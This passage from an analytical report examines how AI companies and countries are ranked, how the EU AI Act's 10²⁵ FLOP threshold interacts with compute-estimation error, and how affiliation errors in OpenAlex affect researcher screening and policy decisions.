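| 20%, 20%, 60% | 60 | 53 | 51 | **72** |

Depending on the weights, IBM, Alphabet or Amazon can come first, and Amazon can also come last of the four companies. Giving staff numbers half the weight and papers and patents a quarter each reproduces the top three that Semafor reported, with IBM ahead of Amazon by a fraction of a point. The Georgetown researchers may have used a different scale and different weights, but staff numbers must have counted heavily, because Amazon finished ahead of Alphabet despite having far fewer papers and patents.

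The scale can affect the order too. If papers count for half and the other measures for a quarter each, Alphabet leads IBM by 71.9 to 71.5. Without Amazon on the list, IBM has the most AI workers, so its staff score rises from 44 to 100, and Alphabet's rises from 39 to 91. IBM then leads by 85.6 to 84.7, although nothing about either company has changed. Standard scores have a similar weakness, because the average and the standard deviation both depend on which other companies are in the sample.

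An analyst who wants a composite score should also publish the separate measures and show how the order changes under other reasonable weights. If the same company stays first under all of them, the result is fairly secure. *Who is leading in AI?* mostly avoids dependence on weights by using a composite only to choose its companies and then reporting each measure separately.

### Newer evidence, especially on Chinese laboratories

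No ranking from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the whole 2023 comparison. Newer rankings cover parts of it, and they suggest that the list of leading Chinese companies has changed more than the American one.

Alibaba ranked third in Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025, with 11, one fewer than Google and ahead of Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Almost half of the 25 notable models it had released since 2014 came out that year. In the 2025 count, DeepSeek had four, ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai had three each, and MiniMax had two.

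The 2023 shortlist included five Chinese companies: Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, SenseTime and Tencent. Only Alibaba and Baidu are among the 20 organisations in Stanford HAI's chart for 2025, and Baidu has just one model. Analysts who kept the old shortlist would miss DeepSeek and most of the other Chinese companies now releasing notable models. American companies can drop out too. Microsoft ranks fourth for notable models since 2014, with 42, but is not in the 2025 chart.

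Paper counts have changed more slowly. Poleg's *Companies Publishing the Most AI Research* uses OpenAlex to compare 2021–2025 with the previous five years. Alphabet and Microsoft still published the most, but several Chinese companies were catching up quickly. Poleg combined subsidiaries with their parents and gave each company full credit. He did not make the manual corrections that the 2023 team made, so the figures for small laboratories need particular caution.

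Some of the Chinese growth began well before 2023. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that Microsoft Research Asia published the most joint papers with universities at AAAI and IJCAI from 2011 to 2017, but Alibaba led in 2019 and 2021.

Chinese companies do especially well in comparisons of open models. Interconnects' *China's top 19 open model labs* ranks them by the quality and quantity of their releases and puts DeepSeek first. Interconnects describes this as a list of outputs, not of raw ability. The ranking relies on its writers' judgement, so another team could not reproduce it from a database, but it can include a new laboratory long before that laboratory has many citations.

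Evidence of adoption supports the same conclusion. According to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, a Stanford analysis found that developers had built 63% of new fine-tuned models on Chinese ones, and that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family. The fine-tuning share is a broader version of the 2023 team's measure of adopted ideas, because it counts choices by thousands of developers instead of the contents of ten large models. But like download counts, it leaves out closed models.

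Staff data are harder to replace. Epoch AI tracks staff numbers at many leading AI companies. It also keeps a daily archive of job postings, but the archive covers only Anthropic and OpenAI, and postings show whom a company wants to hire rather than who works there.

A new comparison would also need a better way to find company papers. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) studied how companies' arXiv papers refer to different AI models. It covered 46 company groups, 35 American and 11 Chinese, and assigned each to its parent company's home country. It identified company papers using the affiliation text in OpenAlex, passages from the papers' source files on arXiv, and the employers listed for the same year on each author's OpenAlex profile.

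Using three kinds of evidence should recover many papers that a search by institution would miss, as the 2023 team's repair did for OpenAI. But if a researcher moves from a university to a company in March, matching by author profile could credit the company with a paper from their old job that appears in June. OpenAlex made much the same mistake when it credited the AlexNet reprint to OpenAI. An analyst could limit such errors by checking the paper itself before accepting a match based only on a profile, at least for the most-cited papers, where one mistake can change a company's rank.

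## How governments use the records, and what errors cost

Governments use these records to compare countries, find AI models that regulation may cover, set policy toward China and screen researchers for links to listed organisations. The harm from an error depends heavily on the use. A few hundred wrongly matched papers hardly change a country's total, but one wrongly matched paper can delay a researcher's grant.

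### Comparing countries

The US National Science Board reports to Congress every two years on the state of American science, using paper counts from Scopus. OECD.AI offers governments national AI figures based on OpenAlex. Denmark is planning a national research portal that will also use OpenAlex, which has matched its subjects to 38 of the OECD's 42 standard research fields as part of that work. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, has combined papers, patents and company records to map AI activity around the world.

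An incorrect figure for a country's share can mislead a minister, but it seldom harms anyone directly. Officials can also allow for known gaps, as the Federal Reserve did when it treated figures for Chinese data centres as lower bounds. Errors matter more for medium-sized countries because a few records can change their position, as the revision of South Korea's count of notable models showed.

### The EU's compute threshold

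Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model is among the most capable, and may pose "systemic risk", if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

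Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the compute figure implies, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

These obligations have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover.

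Amendments to the EU AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems. They did not suspend or defer the obligations on general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

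#### What a developer has to count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the AI Act, but they are not legally binding. An annex lets developers estimate training compute by counting either operations or chip use. The estimate must be accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement, and the developer must document its assumptions.

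The developer must include the compute it used to generate private synthetic data, even for text it threw away. If it generated 100 samples and trained on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out model evaluations, failed experiments and the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. It can also leave out the training of a larger model it used to teach the new one, a technique called distillation.

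Outsiders often lack the information to apply these rules. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses another 3 × 10²⁴ to generate private training text. Both count, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. An analyst who knows only the model's size and the number of training tokens would correctly calculate 8 × 10²⁴ for the training run, but would put the model below the threshold.

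Experts also disagree about which training compute should count. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the JRC by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), recommends counting only the compute of the largest component when a developer builds a model by combining several existing ones. The Commission's guidelines include the compute used to train all the combined parts. If a developer combined ten models trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, the study's rule would give 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, and the Commission's would give 2 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

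#### What a twofold error means near the line

Estimates of training compute from model size and from chip use can differ by up to a factor of two, according to Erben and colleagues. The gap is usually smaller when the developer discloses enough information. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula $6ND$ gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

A twofold error in the compute estimate doesn't change whether the largest models are above the threshold. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would be above it even if the estimate were 31 times too high. But if a model's estimate is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twofold error either way means the true figure could be anywhere from 4 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁵, so the model could be well below the threshold or well above it.

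The table shows how far an estimate must be from the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for its error range to exclude that threshold. The last three rows use the 90% ranges for Epoch AI's confidence labels.

| Source of the estimate | Possible error | Below the threshold if the estimate is under | Above the threshold if the estimate is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, under the Commission's guidelines | 30% | 7.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
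| Outsider, with a twofold error | Factor of 2 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI, "Confident" | Factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI, "Likely" | Factor of 10 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| Epoch AI, "Speculative" | Factor of about 31 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

Even a Confident estimate is quite uncertain. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a model estimated at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP has about a 37% chance of being above the threshold. Exempting all such models would be wrong more than a third of the time, and covering them all would be wrong almost two-thirds of the time.

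#### What public records add to a notification

A developer's notification should be more accurate than any public estimate, because the developer knows the model's size, its training data and how many chips it used. It should also come much earlier. Erben and colleagues think a developer can be confident that it will cross the threshold by the time it commits resources to the main training run, up to two weeks before the run starts. Training then typically takes two to six months, and Epoch AI usually lists a major model only after its release.

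But a notification is reliable only if the developer is honest. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators require two estimates of training compute, one from model size and one from chip use, and treat a more than tenfold gap between them as evidence of a breach. This would catch only crude misreporting. A developer that used 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could report 9 × 10²⁴, and the twofold gap would look like ordinary estimation error.

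Usage records from cloud companies would be stronger evidence. However, about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would often need help from other governments. A developer could also split its training among several cloud providers. The study also recommends protecting whistleblowers. The AI Office has since opened a secure reporting tool for people who work with AI developers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

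Public records are most useful for finding developers that should have notified the Commission but didn't. Regulators can list the companies with enough chips for a large training run, then look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Such a mismatch is a good reason to request documents, but it would be weak grounds for a fine because the developer may have trained the model very efficiently.

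These checks will usually miss a model that a company never releases, because public databases usually have no entry for it. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that such models may still fall under the Act. The Commission's guidelines cover some internal uses, such as when a company needs the model to provide a service to customers.

Regulators also need to know how many models to expect. Erben and colleagues used Epoch AI's data to forecast how many models would be above 10²⁵ FLOP on three dates from August 2025 to August 2026. Their ranges ran from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide to plan hiring. They recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that regulators could concentrate on the most advanced models.

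The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. A full list would help researchers check their estimates, but only imperfectly, because the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

### Export controls and inquiries about China

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Compute estimates help officials judge how well the restrictions work, but they are uncertain enough to change that judgment. Epoch AI's central estimate implies that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI compute. The share would be about 18% at the low end of its range for smuggling and 54% at the high end, if its estimate of China's other chips is left unchanged. Closing the smuggling routes would be a useful addition to the controls at the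 lower share, while at the higher one smugglers would be supplying more compute than all legal sources combined.

Legislators also use publication records. In 2024 the US House of Representatives' select committee on China found thousands of research papers that acknowledged American defence funding and had co-authors at Chinese institutions. Databases often lack funders' names or authors' affiliations, so the count will miss some collaborations. Wrongly matched affiliations can also add collaborations that never took place.

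A correctly matched paper proves that people worked together, but not that they shared sensitive technology. Investigators would have to read the paper to find out what each side contributed. They should also check when the work took place, since an author may have moved to a Chinese university after finishing the research. The total can help in deciding how much to investigate, but treating every paper in it as a security failure would be unfair.

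### Screening researchers

Funders and universities increasingly check whether researchers have links to organisations on government lists. Canada's federal funding agencies, for example, will not fund work that advances certain sensitive technologies, including AI, if a researcher on the project is affiliated with a listed organisation. Screeners often search publication databases for such links, checking both the researcher and their co-authors.

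OpenAlex audited its own data for this use in 2026. It took seven lists or groups of lists from four governments:

- Canada's Named Research Organizations
- the US Department of Defense's 1260H list of Chinese military companies
- the US Consolidated Screening List, which includes the Commerce Department's Entity List for export controls
- the sanctions lists of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC)
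- the list under the US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act
- the UK's sanctions list
- Australia's sanctions list

OpenAlex looked for each listed organisation in ROR and checked that the countries matched. It found 192 organisations with about 4.24 million works between them, an average of about 22,000 each. The list must therefore include some very large research institutions, where many authors probably work on nothing sensitive.

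It then screened about 2.5 million affiliation strings linked to the 192 organisations for one kind of error, the over-merge, in which the software had merged an unrelated organisation into a listed one with a similar name. It found 6,191 of these false links, about 0.25% of the strings, and submitted manual corrections.

OpenAlex linked the "System Equipments Div." of Asahi Engineering, a Japanese company, to a Chinese organisation on the US Entity List whose registered name is essentially "System Equipment". It also linked Engineering-Physics, Inc. to Russia's Institute of Engineering Physics. In both cases the names were similar but the organisations were unrelated.

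#### Why an error rate of 0.25% still matters

An error rate of 0.25% would be excellent in a study of national research output, but a low average does not protect the people whom OpenAlex has matched to the wrong employer. OpenAlex warns that such a mistake can delay a grant, trigger a review for foreign influence or start a compliance inquiry into a relationship that never existed.

The share of wrong matches among people who face screening could also be much higher. Most of the 2.5 million strings presumably belong to people who do work at listed organisations, and few of them will apply for a Canadian grant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 of the correct strings and 1,000 of the wrong ones belong to applicants. Then 1,000 of the 11,000 matches, or about 9%, would be wrong. A screening office should therefore measure the error rate among its own applicants instead of relying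 on the rate for the whole database.

Repeated matches can make a false link look more convincing. If an engineer gives the same affiliation on ten papers, the software may mistake it for a listed organisation ten times, and a screener might take the ten matches as evidence of a long relationship. The engineer's co-authors could then come under suspicion too, since screening also covers collaborators.

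The 6,191 errors are a count of strings. Several researchers can share a string, and one researcher can have several, so the audit cannot show how many people the errors affected.

#### Organisations without a ROR record

A missing ROR record can lead to a false accusation or hide a real link. In the audit's typical error, an innocent company had no record, so OpenAlex assigned it the identifier with the closest name. Removing the bad link fixes that spelling of the company's name, but a new spelling could be matched to the listed organisation again. Adding the company to ROR would be a more lasting remedy.

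If a listed organisation has no ROR record, OpenAlex cannot match any papers to it, so a search by identifier will return nothing even if the organisation's name appears clearly on hundreds of papers. The audit could not find these missed links because it began with organisations already in ROR. OpenAlex does not report how many listed organisations it had to leave out.

Screeners can reduce both kinds of error by searching the original affiliation text as well as the identifiers. For a Chinese organisation, they should search for its name in Chinese characters, its former names and common translations. OpenAlex advises them to read the affiliation text behind every match and check the published paper if necessary. This takes only a few minutes per paper, which is a small burden compared with a mistaken inquiry.

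### Open or proprietary data for official decisions

OpenAlex argues that decisions with such serious consequences should rest on data that anyone can inspect. Its code is public, and a researcher can look up the affiliation text behind a match, see the error and ask for a correction that benefits every user. With a proprietary database, a researcher may not be able to see the record that caused the problem, or even learn which database the funder used.

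The argument is strong, even though OpenAlex has an obvious interest in making it. But correcting the data is easier for some than for others. Paying institutions can edit their own affiliations, while a researcher elsewhere has to email OpenAlex and wait. A correction in OpenAlex also doesn't change a commercial database or an old copy of OpenAlex on a screening company's server.

Proprietary databases are often more complete. Scopus links more papers to German institutions than OpenAlex does, and Dimensions has far fewer badly merged author profiles. A commercial supplier can also offer a contract, staff to answer questions and guaranteed service. These are good reasons for a government to pay for one, especially if missing a real link would have serious consequences.

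A government can use both commercial and open data and still preserve researchers' right of appeal. It could search a commercial database to miss fewer records, then check each important match against the published paper and show that evidence to the researcher. Agreement between two databases is not enough to confirm a match, since both may have copied the same mistake from the publisher. National statistics usually involve no individual to protect, but open data has another advantage there because other countries can repeat the calculation.

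Developers give the AI Office more complete data on training compute than the public has, but the law treats these details as confidential, so researchers cannot check them. Epoch AI publishes its estimates with notes on how it made them, which allows researchers to challenge them.

### Dependence on a few maintainers

Much of this work depends on a few non-profit organisations with limited funds. Priem and colleagues reported that OpenAlex had received a five-year grant of $7.5 million from Arcadia, a charitable foundation, and a two-year grant of $688,000 from the Navigation Fund. OpenAlex said in 2026 that it was on course to earn more than $100,000 a year from charges for heavy use, about a fifteenth of the $1.5 million a year that the Arcadia grant provides on average. It has other income, including memberships and a $3.6 million grant from Wellcome for data on research funding, but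 replacing a major grant would be difficult.

OpenAlex has assessed itself against a set of principles for open research infrastructure and rated itself lower on two of them, building financial reserves and planning how to close responsibly if it had to. A government that relies on the catalogue should therefore make its own plans in case it closes.

Open data makes a closure less damaging, since others can keep using what was released, as OpenAlex did with Microsoft's old catalogue. But a copy soon goes out of date unless someone collects new papers, tracks company mergers and corrects mistakes, and a government may be unable to hire people with the right skills at short notice.

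Epoch AI is similarly central to data on models and chips. Stanford HAI's counts of notable models rely on its data, as did the JRC study's forecast of how many models the AI Act would cover. Jaime Sevilla, who co-wrote the study, is also a co-founder of Epoch AI. His expertise is valuable, but a regulator that consults the database, the study and Sevilla has not consulted three independent sources.

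Governments can help correct the records as well as fund them. OpenAlex has applied about 165,000 affiliation corrections submitted through a tool built by France's research ministry. Governments can also keep dated copies of the data they use, so that they still have it if a service closes and can explain an old decision after the records have changed.

### Do published measures change what developers disclose?

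Organisations sometimes change their behaviour to do better on a published measure. Chinese patent subsidies probably made patent counts a worse guide to useful inventions, but South Korea's new AI policy centre should make records of Korean models more complete.

Legal thresholds create stronger incentives because crossing one costs money. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer need not count compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. The developer in the earlier example could therefore publish its training text and reduce its counted total from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Other researchers would gain a dataset, but the model would be just as capable. Most developers would probably rather accept the obligations than give rivals valuable data.

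A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is 3 × 10²⁴, and a company planning to use slightly more would have a clear reason to stay below it.

Erben and colleagues warn that developers could also time their disclosures to influence the threshold itself. One option they considered was a threshold of a tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a company then announced a run ten times as large, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The announcement alone would change its rivals' obligations, because almost every existing model would fall below the new threshold or only just reach it.

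Analysts would find it hard to tell from public data whether developers are avoiding the current threshold. They could look for an unusual number of models just below 10²⁵ FLOP, but threefold errors would spread the estimates for those models from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ and probably hide the cluster.

Publicity alone does not seem to persuade developers to disclose more. Meta's transparency score fell sharply in 2025 even though researchers were publishing the scores. The AI Act is likely to give regulators much better information, but it may add little to public records. It requires developers to publish a summary of their training data and to give the authorities details of training compute on request. A developer near the compute threshold has a reason to keep those details out of its papers, since outsiders could use them to question its notification.
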